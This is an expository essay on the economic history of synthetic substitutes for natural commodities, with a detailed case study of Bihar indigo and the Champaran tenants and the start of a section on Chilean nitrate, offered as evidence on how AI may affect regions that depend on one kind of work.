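# Synthetic substitutes for natural commodities as evidence on AI and regional job loss

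## How a synthetic substitute takes income from a producer region

A synthetic substitute is a manufactured product that replaces a good people grew, gathered or mined. Chemists have developed many since the nineteenth century, including dyes, fertilisers, fibres, flavourings and rubbers, and several competed with goods on which whole regions depended. Economists and historians have studied what happened to those regions. Their work is of new interest because artificial intelligence (AI) can now do a growing share of the work that some regions sell to the rest of the world, such as call handling and programming. The question is whether the history of regions that depended on one natural commodity can show what AI may do to regions that depend on one kind of work.

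Most of the historical evidence comes from five cases. German firms began to sell synthetic indigo, a blue dye, on a large scale in 1897, and the planters of Bihar in eastern India lost almost all their trade over the following decades. The deserts of northern Chile supplied almost four-fifths of the nitrogen the world used in the 1890s, according to 1914-1918-online's *Nitrate Production in Latin America*, before synthetic nitrogen overtook them. The United States rushed to develop synthetic rubber when Japan cut off its rubber supplies in the Second World War. Synthetic rubber took most of the market, but growers in South-East Asia went on to sell more natural rubber than before. Factories have long made vanillin, the main flavour compound in vanilla, at a small fraction of the cost of the natural pod, but farmers in Madagascar still make a living from the pods. Laboratory-grown diamonds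 are now taking sales from mined ones, and the outcome is still undecided.

These outcomes differ a good deal, but the same price mechanism runs through all of them.

### The price ceiling

Suppose that factories can supply a synthetic in quantity at a unit cost of *c*, which covers materials, labour, the plant and a normal return on the money invested. Some buyers may still prefer the natural good and pay a little more for it. Call that extra the quality premium, *q*. The natural good can then sell for at most

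*c* + *q*,

since at any higher price its buyers would do better with the synthetic. If *q* is zero, the synthetic is a perfect substitute: buyers treat the two as the same good and only price decides between them. The premium can even be negative, when the factory product is more uniform or easier to use, and growers must then sell for less than the factory's cost.

*An Economic Analysis of the Development of Substitutes with Some Illustrative Examples* (Spriggs, 1975) describes the manufacturer's decision to invest in a substitute. An entrepreneur invests if the price of the natural good, minus an allowance for the difference in quality, covers the lowest average cost at which a factory could make the substitute. Spriggs calls the natural price at which investment becomes profitable the "critical price". The further the actual price rises above it, the more money goes into the substitute,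 so a long period of high prices for a region's commodity attracts investment in the research that will end it. Even a temporary shortage can be enough. If a crop fails and the price jumps, manufacturers start production, and by the time the crop recovers, experience and larger plants may have cut their costs so far that they stay in the market.

Growers with low costs can survive under the price ceiling set by a substitute. *Resource Depletion Under Technological Uncertainty* (Dasgupta and Stiglitz, 1981) models an exhaustible resource and a perfect substitute with a constant unit cost. In the model, resource owners undercut the substitute for as long as they have stock left and can extract it for less than that cost, and the substitute goes unused during that time. Most natural commodities come from many producers with different costs, so the ceiling drives out high-cost producers and leaves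 low-cost ones with thinner margins.

In an invented example, three growers each sell 100 kilos at 10 a kilo. Then a factory offers a synthetic at 6 a kilo. Buyers will pay 1 more for the natural good, so the growers can charge at most 7.

| | Cost per kilo | Profit at a price of 10 | Profit at a price of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grower A | 3 | 700 | 400 |
| Grower B | 6 | 400 | 100 |
| Grower C | 9 | 100 | closes |
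| All three | | 1,200 | 500 |

The region's sales fall from 3,000 to 1,400. Buyers save 600 of the lost 1,600 because A and B now sell their 200 kilos at a lower price. The other 1,000 is C's former sales, 900 of which paid for labour and supplies. Grower A, who remains comfortably in business, loses three times as much profit as C, who closes. A full measure of the damage would therefore include the surviving growers' lost profits and the effect on C's workers, as well as the closure. If the factory's cost later falls to 4 and the premium disappears, only A stays in business, with a profit of 100.

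Real ceilings are softer than this because buyers have machinery and recipes suited to the material they know, and they switch slowly. A World Bank staff paper of the late 1970s, *An Econometric Model of The World Rubber Economy*, estimated that a 10 percent rise in the price of natural rubber relative to synthetic reduced natural rubber's market share by about 1.4 percent in the short run and about 12 percent in the long run. The ceiling also depends on the synthetic factories staying open. Soon after the Second World War, Time's *Up Crude, Up Synthetic* reported that natural rubber was priced at 23.5 cents a pound, while American plants made synthetic for an average of 18.5 cents. The United States had planned to shut about two-thirds of its synthetic industry, but with natural rubber at that price, it could keep most of its low-cost plants running.

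### Market share and output

A natural good can lose most of its market while its growers sell more of it every year. The reason is arithmetic:

natural output = natural share × total market.

Suppose a natural good supplies all of a 100-tonne market. A synthetic arrives, the natural share falls to 40 percent, and the market triples to 300 tonnes. Natural output then rises by 20 percent, to 120 tonnes. But the price has probably fallen, and if it has fallen by more than a sixth, growers take in less money than before.

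Rubber in the 1960s came close to this pattern. The United Nations' industrial development agency, UNIDO, found that natural rubber's share fell from about 45 percent to about a third during the decade, but growers still sold everything they produced. UNIDO also judged that cheap synthetic rubber was the main cause of the falling price of natural rubber, which would otherwise have been extremely scarce and expensive. These growers mainly lost the high price they could have charged without synthetic competition.

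The two terms on the right of the identity are not independent. In Spriggs's analysis, a cheaper substitute lowers the price for everyone, which enlarges the total market. Some of the substitute's sales are therefore new, and only the rest displace the natural good. So rapid growth in synthetic sales is a poor measure of what growers have lost.

Employment can fall even when output holds steady. Producers who want to stay under the price ceiling must cut costs, and labour is often the largest. Around 1930, Time's *Business & Finance* reported that the Guggenheim process, a new way of extracting Chilean nitrate that the industry was adopting to meet synthetic competition, reduced labour costs by 75 percent. A nitrate district that used this process could have maintained its output and still lost most of its wages.

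### Who bears the loss

How much a lower price hurts people depends on what else they can do with their land, equipment and skills. Economists call these *specific assets* when they are worth much less in any other use. A rubber tree, for example, gives no latex for about six years after planting and then yields for another 25 to 30, and nobody can convert a half-grown plantation to another use without losing what it cost. Owners of such assets keep producing after the price falls below their full cost, as long as it covers their running costs. If grower C's full cost is 9 a kilo and 3 of that repays the expense of planting, C's running cost is only 6, and C will go on selling at 7 until the trees are worn out, without ever fully recovering the investment. Incomes in a region of such growers therefore fall years before output does. *An Econometric Model of The World Rubber Economy* estimates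 that a 10 percent fall in price reduced the supply of natural rubber by only about 2 percent in the short term, which fits this pattern.

*Incidence* means who finally bears a loss (owners, tenants, wage workers or the state), regardless of who is hit first. Suppose that C has no planting costs to repay and that wages make up most of its cost of 9 a kilo. If C's workers have no other employer within reach, C may cut the wage bill by 2 a kilo and stay open. Output then stays the same, but the workers bear 200 of the loss. In general, the loss falls on whoever is least able to go elsewhere.

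A synthetic substitute can also take income from a government. Chile taxed its nitrate exports, and Lüders and Wagner link the tax to the country's market power over a mineral that buyers could not replace. They also suggest that such a tax may outlast that market power, because a treasury that draws much of its revenue from one source resists reform. Time reported that when the nitrate producers merged around 1930, Chile agreed to replace a tax that had brought in $30 million the year before with dividends from the merged company, probably a smaller sum. The Chilean government thus absorbed part of the price cut that synthetic nitrogen forced on the producers.

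People escape a loss by *reallocation*, moving workers and capital from a shrinking activity into others. Rubber planters in South-East Asia, for instance, turned to oil palm. It helped that palm oil was not also losing sales to a synthetic substitute. Ratledge (2010), in *The impact of biotechnology on international commodity trade*, warned that later substitutions might be harder to escape than those of indigo and rubber, because they could come faster, affect many commodities at once and leave poor countries with fewer other exports.

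Workers in a producer region, such as rubber tappers in Malaysia, can seldom take jobs making the synthetic, because the factories are usually in other countries. Dunham pointed out in *Spatial Implications in the Competition between Natural and Synthetic Products* that natural goods come largely from poorer countries, while synthetics come from industrial ones, close to the refineries and chemical works that supply them. In 1972–74 developing countries grew 98 percent of the world's natural rubber and made less than 4 percent of the synthetic.

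For a whole country, the loss shows up in its *terms of trade*, the prices of its exports relative to the prices of its imports. If the price of rubber falls by 30 percent and the price of machinery stays the same, a machine that used to cost 100 tonnes of rubber costs 143. Buyers gain what the growers lose on each tonne, but few of them live in the producing country, because about nine-tenths of the world's natural rubber was exported.

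### Why specialised regions suffer more

If the price of a commodity falls by 30 percent, the regions that produce it lose income even if they sell as much as before. A specialised region that earns 80 percent of its income from the commodity loses 24 percent of its total income, while a diversified region that earns 10 percent of its income from it loses 3 percent.

The gap widens when people look for other work. If the two shares hold for jobs as well as income, and a quarter of the commodity's workers lose their jobs, then 20 of every 100 workers in the specialised region need new ones. The other employers there have only 20 workers in total, so they would have to double in size to absorb them. In the diversified region, two or three of every 100 workers need new jobs, and the remaining employers would have to grow by less than 3 percent. The specialised region's other employers are also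 in worse health, because its shops and builders have just lost many of their customers. Malaya and Singapore in the 1960s were closer to the specialised case than most places. A newspaper report of August 1964, *Economic Crisis Looming For Rubber Producers*, put the number of people engaged in the rubber industry at more than three million, nearly a third of the population, and added that Malaysia's development budget depended largely on rubber's export earnings.

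The best measurements of this effect come from trade policy. Brazil cut its tariffs in the early 1990s, which lowered prices much more in some industries than in others. Kovak (2013), in *Regional Effects of Trade Reform*, weighted those price changes by each region's mix of industries and compared the result with local wages. In regions where the reform lowered prices by 10 percentage points more, wages fell by 4 percentage points more. Because the study compares regions, it does not measure the effect on Brazil as a whole. A lower price affects a local employer in much the same way whether it comes from a tariff cut or a synthetic substitute, so the direction of the finding probably carries over to substitutes, though the size may not.

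Dix-Carneiro and Kovak (2014) followed the same Brazilian regions for two decades and found that the effects on wages and employment in the formal sector (jobs registered with the state) grew steadily. Migration away from the places that did badly did not even out the differences. They can account for this with a model in which labour works alongside assets specific to an industry. Reallocation may therefore take longer than a working person can wait.

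### Two measures of speed

The speed of substitution matters because a planter with ten years' notice can let old trees die and plant something else. In the cases that follow, "speed" refers to two periods, the number of years from the first laboratory synthesis to commercial launch and the number of years from launch until the natural good's market share, by quantity, falls below half.

The years before a substitute's launch give producers warning, but the price of the commodity can fall during that time. In Dasgupta and Stiglitz's model, if nobody knows beforehand when the invention will come, the price of the resource drops on the day it arrives, before anyone has produced the substitute, because owners who were holding back stock for a time of scarcity no longer have a reason to wait. This could apply to nitrate or diamonds, which owners can leave in the ground, but it applies less to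 indigo planters, who can't hold back a standing crop in the same way.

After launch, market shares often trace an S-shaped curve. Nakicenovic (1985), in *Patterns of Change*, used a formula that the researchers Fisher and Pry had proposed in 1970. If *f* is the new product's share of the market and *t* is time, then

*f* / (1 − *f*) = exp(α*t* + β),

where α and β are constants and a larger α means a faster takeover. The climb from 10 to 50 percent takes exactly as long as the climb from 50 to 90. Bessemer's process, the first to make steel in very large tonnages, replaced the older methods in the United States within about two decades and supplied almost 90 percent of American steel by 1880.

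Fisher and Pry assumed that once a substitute has taken the first few percent of a market, it will go on to take the rest. That is reasonable for two ways of making the same steel, but much less safe where some buyers will pay a premium for the natural good or growers can cut their own costs. Rubber and vanilla are both exceptions. Even a fast loss of share need not ruin growers, since by the identity above a natural good can fall below half of a growing market while its growers sell more than ever.

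## Indigo: German dye and the growers of Bihar

For most of the nineteenth century, the textile industry got its best blue dye from the leaves of the indigo plant. Much of the finest came from northern Bihar, then part of the British province of Bengal, where European planters ran the trade. Their workers steeped the leaves in vats until they fermented, then beat the liquid to mix in air, which made the blue dye sink. They boiled and dried the sediment and cut it into cakes for export through Calcutta. People in Bihar used the word "factory" for both the vats and the estate around them. In Champaran, the Bihar district that grew the most indigo, tenant farmers raised about three-quarters of the crop under the factories' direction. A fall in the price of indigo could therefore hurt the planters, their tenants or the labourers at the vats, and these groups fared differently.

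### From synthesis to launch

Chemists who could make a substitute for natural indigo stood to gain a large market. *Plantation science* (Kumar 2007) cites an estimate that the world's natural indigo was worth an average of 80 million marks a year between 1880 and 1896, as much as the combined sales of all European factories that made dyes from coal tar.

Adolf Baeyer, a German chemist, began work on indigo in 1865. He made it in the laboratory in 1878, and by a different route in 1880. Two German chemical companies, BASF and Hoechst, joined him in a research agreement, and in 1880 BASF began to sell a half-finished product that printers could turn into indigo on the cloth. It cost twice as much as natural indigo, and it failed. Chemists understood the structure of the indigo molecule by 1883, but they had no cheap and plentiful material from which to make it. Carl Heumann in Zurich solved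 that problem in 1890 with a route that started from naphthalene, a substance in coal tar. BASF and Hoechst bought the rights at once and spent seven years working out how to use it on an industrial scale. BASF launched its synthetic indigo in July 1897, and Hoechst soon followed.

The planters had 19 years between the first synthesis and the launch, but they made little use of them. In 1893 John Augustus Voelcker, an agricultural chemist whom the colonial government had asked to report on Indian farming, urged them to pool their money and hire a respected scientist to study the whole manufacturing process. They did not do so because, Kumar argues, they felt no pressure from the market. They had some reason for confidence. Synthetic alizarin had already replaced the red dye from madder root, but several synthetic blues had failed to win over indigo's customers, who valued how well natural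 indigo held its colour. Unlike those blues, the new German product was chemically indigo.

### How fast the trade fell

Cotton printers, the largest group of customers, switched first. A colourist at Broad Oak, a leading English printworks, recalled that the works received its first sample cask of BASF's indigo on 17 August 1897. The works last mentioned natural indigo on 1 March 1900, and from then until the First World War it used only the German product. Printers liked the synthetic dye because it was pure and equally strong in every batch, unlike the cakes from Bihar.

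Indigo exports from Calcutta fell within a decade to less than a fifth of their 1895–96 level. *The Political Economy of Indigo farming in India and Champaran Satyagraha* (Singh 2017) shows the trade in natural indigo falling 47 percent, from 169,523 hundredweight in 1896–97 to 89,750 in 1901–02. (Singh labels this series as the London market, but the values are in rupees and the quantities look like India's total exports.) The average value of a hundredweight also fell by about 20 percent, from Rs 258 to Rs 206, so the total value of the trade fell by 58 percent. India exported 35,102 hundredweight in 1906–07 and 11,857 in 1912–13.

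If the world used at least as much indigo in 1902 as in 1897, these quantities suggest that natural indigo lost half its market in roughly five years. By 1915, 90 percent of the world's dyers and printers had switched to synthetic indigo, according to figures the head of India's main agricultural research institute presented to a government conference.

Natural indigo sold in London for about £20 a hundredweight every year from 1906–07 to 1911–12, even though India's exports fell by 45 percent. The price most likely held because the remaining customers had particular uses for it. Woollen dyers preferred natural indigo for technical reasons, and others added a little of it to the synthetic for fastness or for a coppery red tinge. The quality premium in the price ceiling was negative for cotton printers and positive for some woollen dyers. The planters lost the cotton printers almost at once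 but kept some of those woollen dyers.

The area under indigo fell too. The best series covers only Champaran and comes from Prasad's *Satyagraha in Champaran*, a history of the tenants' struggle against the planters.

| Champaran | Acres under indigo |
|---|---|
| 1892–97 (survey) | 95,970 |
| 1905 | 47,800 |
| 1914 | 8,100 |
| 1916 | 21,900 |
| 1917 | 26,848 |

Elsewhere in the book Prasad puts the yearly average for 1892–97 at 91,000 acres. Singh gives 370,000 acres, a figure taken from a magazine article on indigo planting. He seems to mean all of Tirhut, the wider region that included Champaran. But he does not say clearly which region the figure covers or give a year, so it cannot serve as a starting point for measuring the decline.

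### The planters' defence

The planters could hardly respond by cutting wages, because the peasants were already restive. They asked for a tariff to protect natural indigo in Britain, but the British government refused because it was committed to free trade. Their remaining option was to make the natural dye cheaper and purer.

The planters started research late but pursued it seriously. Between 1898 and 1904 five laboratories and experimental stations opened in Bihar. The planters' association hired Christopher Rawson, a chemist who knew the English dye trade, to improve the extraction of dye from the leaf. He devised a process that used ammonia gas in place of air, but it never worked outside the laboratory. Cyril Bergtheil, a bacteriologist, came from England to study the fermentation but could suggest only small adjustments to temperature and acidity. At the end of 1900 the planters asked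 for public money, pointing out that governments had helped growers of tea and sugar cane. The Bengal government agreed, and by 1903 the state was paying for all the research on natural indigo in India.

The greatest success was Java indigo, a variety that researchers at the Dalsingserai station had found by 1903 to yield about 50 percent more than the local plant. One report put its yield at 12 to 14 seers of dye an acre, against an average of 8 (a seer is a little under a kilogram). The seed had such a hard coat that only 3 percent germinated, until Bergtheil and his colleagues soaked it in sulphuric acid and raised the rate to 95 percent. Planters began to grow the new variety in 1904, but in 1909 a wilt disease destroyed much of the crop. The disease grew worse in the following years and ruined the seed supply, which forced planters back to the older variety. No one found a cure, and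 the last station devoted to indigo closed in 1913 at the planters' own request.

Higher yields did lower costs. T. R. Filgate, the secretary of the planters' association, said that the new plant and better methods together let planters produce indigo at half its former cost. But D. J. Reid, another planter, calculated that natural indigo was still on average 35 percent more expensive than synthetic in the years before the war. Planters would have had to cut their price by another 26 percent to match it.

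A comparison from 1907 shows where such a gap came from. Jules Karpeles, a London broker who dealt in Bengal indigo, sent the planters' association the prices of the two products, which Kumar, in *Plantation Indigo and Synthetic Indigo*, reproduces. A pound of synthetic contained 20 percent pure dye and cost 9 pence. A pound of natural contained 63 percent and cost 36 pence. For a pound of pure dye, a buyer therefore paid

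synthetic: 9 ÷ 0.20 = 45 pence

natural: 36 ÷ 0.63 = 57 pence,

which made the natural dye about 27 percent dearer.

The planters disputed the method. They argued that the other 37 percent of the cake, which chemists counted as impurities, also helped to colour the cloth, so pure synthetic dye was not really indigo. "One might as well call albumen an egg or starch a potato," wrote the planter Keith MacDonald. At Karpeles's prices, a pound of natural indigo was worth its 36 pence only if it coloured as much cloth as 0.8 pounds of pure dye. It contained 0.63 pounds, so the impurities had to increase the amount of cloth it coloured by 27 percent. In 1907 the planters staged a public trial at a textile mill in Cawnpore, where Bergtheil dyed matching pieces of woollen serge in natural and synthetic vats containing equal amounts of pure dye. The natural vat gave a deeper and richer blue each time.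 Kumar reports no measurement of how much deeper, so the trial does not settle whether the difference was worth the extra 27 percent. The trial also used wool, where natural indigo was already holding on, whereas the planters had lost most of their sales in cotton printing.

Historians disagree about how far the planters were to blame for their defeat. Peter Reed, a historian of chemistry, portrayed them as sceptics who were slow to use scientific results. Kumar considers this exaggerated, and the planters' record after 1897 supports him. They paid for laboratories, recruited trained staff and took up the Java plant quickly. Filgate conceded that they had done too little before 1897.

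They may also have missed a chance later. William Bloxam, a chemist who left India after officials and planters lost patience with him, continued his work at the University of Leeds and reported that indigo leaves held twice as much of the colour-giving substance as chemists had believed. If he was right, planters were wasting a lot of dye. Raphael Meldola, a leading British chemist whom the government's advisers consulted in 1909, thought the finding worthwhile but pointed out that the planters still had to discover where they were losing the colour and whether they could recover it on a commercial scale. The planters never answered either question. Bergtheil rejected Bloxam's results, and the officials in India trusted Bergtheil.

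Even successful research might not have been enough for the planters, because the German firms kept cutting their own costs and already sold a purer dye. Each round of plant selection took a year, since the crop needed that long to flower. As the industry shrank, the government had less reason to support it. The central authorities in India moved their effort to a new institute for all crops and left indigo to the province.

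In the same years, British policy shifted from supporting natural indigo to favouring synthetic. The government had required natural indigo in naval uniforms, which guaranteed growers a small market. It dropped the rule in 1908 at the request of the navy, which wanted the cheaper synthetic dye. A new patent law that took effect the same year required foreign firms to work their British patents in Britain or risk losing them. Hoechst responded with a factory at Ellesmere Port in north-west England, whose output of synthetic indigo rose from 9 tons in 1908 to 293 tons in 1913.

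Many planters moved into other businesses. Some turned their indigo works into sugar factories or grew sugar, tobacco and flax beside a little indigo. The Bihar Indigo Planters' Association dropped "Indigo" from its name in 1905. Other planters sold up, at a heavy loss if they held assets with no other use. Gillanders, Arbuthnot and Company, a Calcutta firm that had financed scores of indigo factories, offered its last one for sale in 1906 at a tenth of its value.

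### The wartime revival

The First World War cut off German supplies and briefly revived the natural indigo trade. Planters in Champaran more than tripled their indigo acreage between 1914 and 1917. British dyers wanted natural indigo again, but as a paste of fixed strength, like the synthetic dye. The British government would help the planters only if they agreed to supply this paste.

High shipping costs hampered the plan. For the same amount of dye, a 20 percent paste weighed three times as much as 60 percent cakes, so it cost three times as much to ship, at a time when freight charges were soaring. The organisers moved the paste-making to England. Then bad weather ruined the Bihar crop of 1918–19, the price in Calcutta jumped, and planters sold their indigo there instead. British manufacturers had taken over Hoechst's English plant during the war and were by then making synthetic indigo,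 which dyers bought as soon as they could. Prasad wrote in 1928 that Champaran had practically ceased to grow indigo over the previous ten years.

### What tenants owed the planters

Who bore the loss of exports depended on the terms on which people grew indigo, and Prasad's history is the fullest source on these. Prasad was a lawyer who worked for Mohandas Gandhi in Champaran in 1917 and later became India's first president. He wrote the history in 1918 and 1919 as a participant on the tenants' side, and he seldom gives the planters the benefit of the doubt. But many of his figures come from official surveys, court judgments and the planters' own admissions.

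Under the usual arrangement in Champaran, called *tinkathia* ("three kathas"), a tenant had to grow indigo on three of the 20 kathas in each bigha (a local measure of land) he rented, or 15 percent of his land. Until about 1867, the requirement was five kathas. The factory's staff chose the plot and supervised the work. The planter paid a fixed price per bigha if the crop was good and less if it was poor, and a tenant who refused to grow indigo owed heavy damages. Many contracts ran for 20 years or more.

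Tenants had complained about this system long before the German dye appeared. In 1867 they refused to sow indigo at one of the largest factories in the district, and the regional commissioner reported that they grew the crop at a loss. After new disturbances in 1908, the government sent W. R. Gourlay, its director of agriculture, to investigate. He found that indigo did not pay the tenants, took up their best land and used labour they could have employed more profitably elsewhere. That year, tenants told a reporter from the *Statesman*, a Calcutta newspaper, that they received Rs 19 for a bigha of indigo and could make Rs 40 to Rs 50 from their own crops on the same land. They said they had been willing to grow indigo when food was cheap, but grain prices had since risen. Their discontent was therefore at least partly unrelated to synthetic dye.

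When the world price of indigo fell, the planters paid tenants more for the crop, under pressure from the government. The rate rose from Rs 12.44 an acre in 1897 to Rs 13.50 in 1909. The planters recovered their losses by charging tenants for permission to stop growing indigo.

### Charging for release

The planters could do this because they were also the landlords in much of Champaran. The Bettiah estate, the district's largest landowner, had fallen deep into debt and raised a loan in England in 1888. To help repay it, the estate permanently leased many villages to 14 indigo factories at a fixed rent, so any increase in what the tenants paid would go to the planters.

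Under the Bengal Tenancy Act, a landlord and an established tenant could not agree to raise the rent by more than 12.5 percent. But the planters had secured an exception when the legislature debated the measure in 1883. The limit did not apply if a tenant's rent was low because he had to grow a particular crop for the landlord, and the landlord released him from that duty. W. S. Irwin, the manager of the Motihari factory, took legal advice on this clause and began to offer tenants their release in 1911–12, and other factories followed. The government opened about 17 special offices, which registered 30,710 of these agreements between 1912 and 1914. Rents rose by 50 percent at the Turkaulia factory, 55 percent at Jalaha, 60 percent at Motihari and 75 percent at Peepra. The average was about 60 percent. Prasad takes these rates from a letter Irwin himself sent to a newspaper, so partisanship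 is unlikely to have inflated them.

Suppose a tenant rented 20 bighas for Rs 60 a year and had to grow indigo on three of them. The ordinary limit would have let his landlord raise the rent by Rs 7.50, but the Motihari terms raised it by Rs 36.

| Tenant with a rent of Rs 60 | Yearly rent |
|---|---|
| Before release from indigo | Rs 60.00 |
| With the usual maximum increase of 12.5 percent | Rs 67.50 |
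| After an increase of 60 percent | Rs 96.00 |
| After the official settlement of 1917 | Rs 86.64 |

Individual cases varied widely. The India Forum's *Chronicles of the Champaran Satyagraha* (2022), which reviews a collection of 165 statements that peasants made to Gandhi's helpers, quotes two. A widow named Rupia had to pay Rs 16.50 instead of Rs 10.50, an increase of 57 percent, and then lost the land. Mangra Chamar was a 15-year-old boy whose family removed dead cattle from the village, and his rent rose from Rs 20 to Rs 25.

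Where planters had only temporary leases, a higher rent was of less use to them because the Bettiah estate could claim it when the lease ended, so they took a lump sum instead, called *tawan*, or damages. The usual rate was Rs 50 to Rs 60 for each acre that the tenant had been obliged to plant with indigo. At the Jalaha factory's rate of Rs 55 a bigha, the tenant with three bighas of indigo would have owed Rs 165, nearly three years' rent. Few tenants had that much money. The rest handed over cattle or signed interest-bearing bonds, some of which falsely described the debt as a loan for a wedding or a funeral. Prasad estimates that planters released about 18,000 acres from the indigo obligation in this way, for Rs 900,000 to Rs 1 million.

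Some factories found more inventive ways to get money from their tenants. When tenants of the Sathi factory stopped growing indigo in 1908, the factory began charging them Rs 3 a bigha for water from its canal, which they had used for free. It charged even those whose fields the canal could not reach. At Jalaha the manager, J. V. Jameson, avoided the legal limit by having tenants give up their land and take it back at a higher rent, since the law set no maximum for a new tenancy. A judge found that at least 95 of the 125 tenants in one village had surrendered their land in the same year. The tenant in the case before him had supposedly given up his holding on 9 April 1913 and rented it again the next day.

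### Whether the tenants agreed

The planters maintained that tenants had agreed to all this voluntarily, because they were sick of indigo and glad to pay to stop growing it. They also said relations had been good until outside agitators arrived. The tenants told Gandhi that the factories had forced them to sign, and some described beatings, confinement and false prosecutions.

The courts gave neither side a complete victory. In 1915 a district judge, A. E. Scroope, acquitted 15 tenants of defaming the Peepra factory. He concluded that the factory had stopped people from cultivating their fields until they signed, and found it "hard to imagine a more unfair stimulus to execute a document". But the officials who revised the district's land records accepted most of the new rents as valid. Nine tenants of Turkaulia sued as a test, and all of them lost in the first court. On appeal, a judge ruled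 for five of them because the factory could not prove that they had ever been obliged to grow indigo, and ruled against the other four.

The planters' account is at least arithmetically plausible. By the tenants' own figures, a bigha brought in Rs 21 to Rs 31 more without indigo than with it. The tenant in the example above would pay Rs 36 to gain Rs 63 to Rs 93 a year on his three bighas, before any difference in cultivation costs. He might well have signed if his only alternative was to keep growing indigo.

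But he would probably have done better to wait. By 1905 planters had already halved the area under indigo in Champaran, and many factories in the neighbouring districts had closed. Tenants said they refused the first offers because indigo was dying out and they would soon be free of it without paying anything. If they were right, the Rs 36 bought nothing. A pseudonymous letter in the *Statesman* in 1917 argued that either indigo did not pay the tenant, in which case his complaints were just, or the planters had taken a large sum from him for a worthless release.

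Prasad adds that when the war made indigo profitable again, planters made tenants they had released go back to growing it. If so, some tenants did not even keep the release they had paid for.

### The enquiry of 1917 and the Act

Gandhi came to Champaran in April 1917. He and his helpers took full statements from more than 8,000 tenants in 850 villages. The campaign became his first *satyagraha*, or non-violent resistance, in India. In June the provincial government appointed a committee of enquiry made up of Gandhi, officials, and representatives of the landlords and the planters. Jameson objected that Gandhi would be judging his own case. But all the members, including the planters' representative, signed the committee's report in October, and the government accepted almost all of it.

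The committee recommended abolishing *tinkathia*. Tenants could still choose to grow indigo, but for no more than three years at a time, on fields they chose and at a price based on weight. The committee also reduced the recent rent increases by 26 percent at Motihari, Peepra and two smaller factories, and by 20 percent at Turkaulia. For the tenant whose rent had gone from Rs 60 to Rs 96, this took Rs 9.36 off the Rs 36 increase. He still paid Rs 86.64, an increase of 44 percent, which was well above the ordinary legal limit.

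Those who had paid a lump sum were to get a quarter of it back, about Rs 41 of the Rs 165 in the earlier example. Tenants of another factory, Bhelwa, received nothing. Jameson had collected at least Rs 120,000 from them and then sold the factory, and the government thought it unjust to make the new owners repay money they had never received.

Gandhi accepted these terms because cancelling the agreements altogether would have required tenants to bring about 50,000 lawsuits, with the burden of proof on the tenant in each. According to Irwin, Gandhi had asked for a 40 percent cut in the rent increases, and the planters had offered 25. The planters were still furious. Irwin stood to repay Rs 80,000 in lump sums and publicly withdrew his consent to the rent cut. The planters' legal adviser called the refunds equivalent to extortion, arguing that more than three years had passed and no court could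 have ordered them. The government introduced a bill in November 1917, and Singh dates the Champaran Agrarian Act, which ended *tinkathia*, to 1 May 1918.

### Who was worse off

Singh concludes that the collapse in the price of natural indigo was the main reason for the farmers' distress. This is true of the charges for release, which planters would have had no reason to invent while indigo was still profitable, but it is much less convincing as an explanation of rural poverty in general. The tenants' grievances were at least 30 years older than synthetic indigo. In Bengal proper, growers rebelled against the crop around 1860, and it disappeared from their districts soon after the government restrained the planters' use of force. Kumar cites a study by the economic historian I. Ray, who found that Indians lost money overall from the industry after 1830. Growers who had been forced to produce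 indigo at a loss would not necessarily have become poorer when it disappeared.

Champaran also depended less on indigo than its fame suggests. Even in the 1890s, indigo occupied only 6.6 percent of cultivated land, while rice covered more than half. Indigo fields were good for wheat and maize, so tenants could change crops within a season. The vats had little use beyond indigo, but they belonged to the planters. Under market forces alone, most of the loss would have fallen on the planters and their creditors. The planters were able to shift it to their tenants because they held power over the land and the law let them use it for long enough. Irwin alone gained Rs 50,000 a year from higher rents, a lasting income whose capital value Prasad puts at Rs 1 million.

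So the tenants were probably better off than if they had gone on growing indigo on the old terms, but clearly worse off than if the planters had simply shut their factories. The 1917 settlement made up only part of that difference, and Prasad's summary includes no repayment of the higher rents that tenants had already paid for several years.

Factory labourers lost their wages when the work ended, and they had no land on which to grow other crops unless they also held tenancies. Some 33,000 people worked in Champaran's indigo factories in the 1890s, in a district of about 1.9 million. Some lost their jobs to lower-paid workers even before the factories closed. In 1908, tenants told the *Statesman* that their factory had dismissed labourers who earned 4 annas a day and made tenants do the same work for about a third of that. No one collected figures on what the labourers did afterwards, and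 Gandhi's 1917 campaign was not mainly about them. The India Forum's reviewer points out that Gandhi's closest helpers were town lawyers, and that Rajkumar Shukla, the farmer who persuaded him to come, was a moneylender who by his own account earned Rs 1,600 to Rs 2,000 a month in interest. The committee dealt with rents, leases and forced labour, and offered nothing to people who had lost their wages.

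## Nitrogen: synthetic fertiliser and Chile's nitrate provinces

Tenants in Champaran could replace indigo with wheat, but the people of northern Chile, which lost a much bigger trade to a synthetic, could not turn to farming. They lived in the Atacama Desert, one of the driest places on earth, where companies mined sodium nitrate, refined it and exported it as fertiliser and as a raw material for explosives. Nearly all of it came from two provinces, Tarapacá and Antofagasta. The companies' head offices and banks were more than 1,000 kilometres to the south, in Santiago, the capital, and the port of Valparaíso. After German chemists learned to make nitrogen compounds from air, the nitrate provinces fared very differently from these two cities.

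### Chile's dependence on nitrate

Plants need nitrogen, and most cannot take it from the air, so farmers add it to the soil in manure or in salts such as nitrate. Chile won its nitrate deposits from Peru and Bolivia in the War of the Pacific (1879–83), and no other country had natural nitrate on a comparable scale. Before 1914, explosives makers bought about a fifth of Chile's nitrate exports, according to 1914-1918-online, and most of the rest went to farms.

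A nitrate works, or *oficina*, needed many labourers. They blasted the ore out of the desert crust, carted it to the works and boiled it in tanks until the nitrate dissolved. Few people lived nearby, so the companies sent agents to central and southern Chile and to Bolivia to recruit workers with small cash advances. Each works had its own camp, where the company owned the houses.

At its peak, nitrate made up more than three-quarters of Chile's exports by value and supplied over half of the state's revenue, according to *From Boom to Bust*, Rodríguez-Morales's study of how Chile's regions changed after the trade collapsed. Carrera Galleguillos (2020), in *Quasi-experiments in Competition and Public Policy*, puts nitrate's share at 70 percent of exports and 45 percent of revenue for 1880 to 1914 as a whole.

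The Chilean treasury's dependence on nitrate fell well before the nitrate trade did. Nitrate supplied 68 percent of ordinary revenue in 1894 and 53 percent in 1913, but only 24 percent in 1929, according to industry figures of 1930 in Album Desierto's *Exports of Nitrate and their percentage of Contribution to the Ordinary Income*. Between 1913 and 1929 ordinary revenue more than doubled, while nitrate revenue rose by about a tenth. Neither increase appears to be adjusted for inflation. The state had found other things to tax, but the nitrate provinces had fewer alternatives, even though Antofagasta also had copper.

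### Nitrogen from the air

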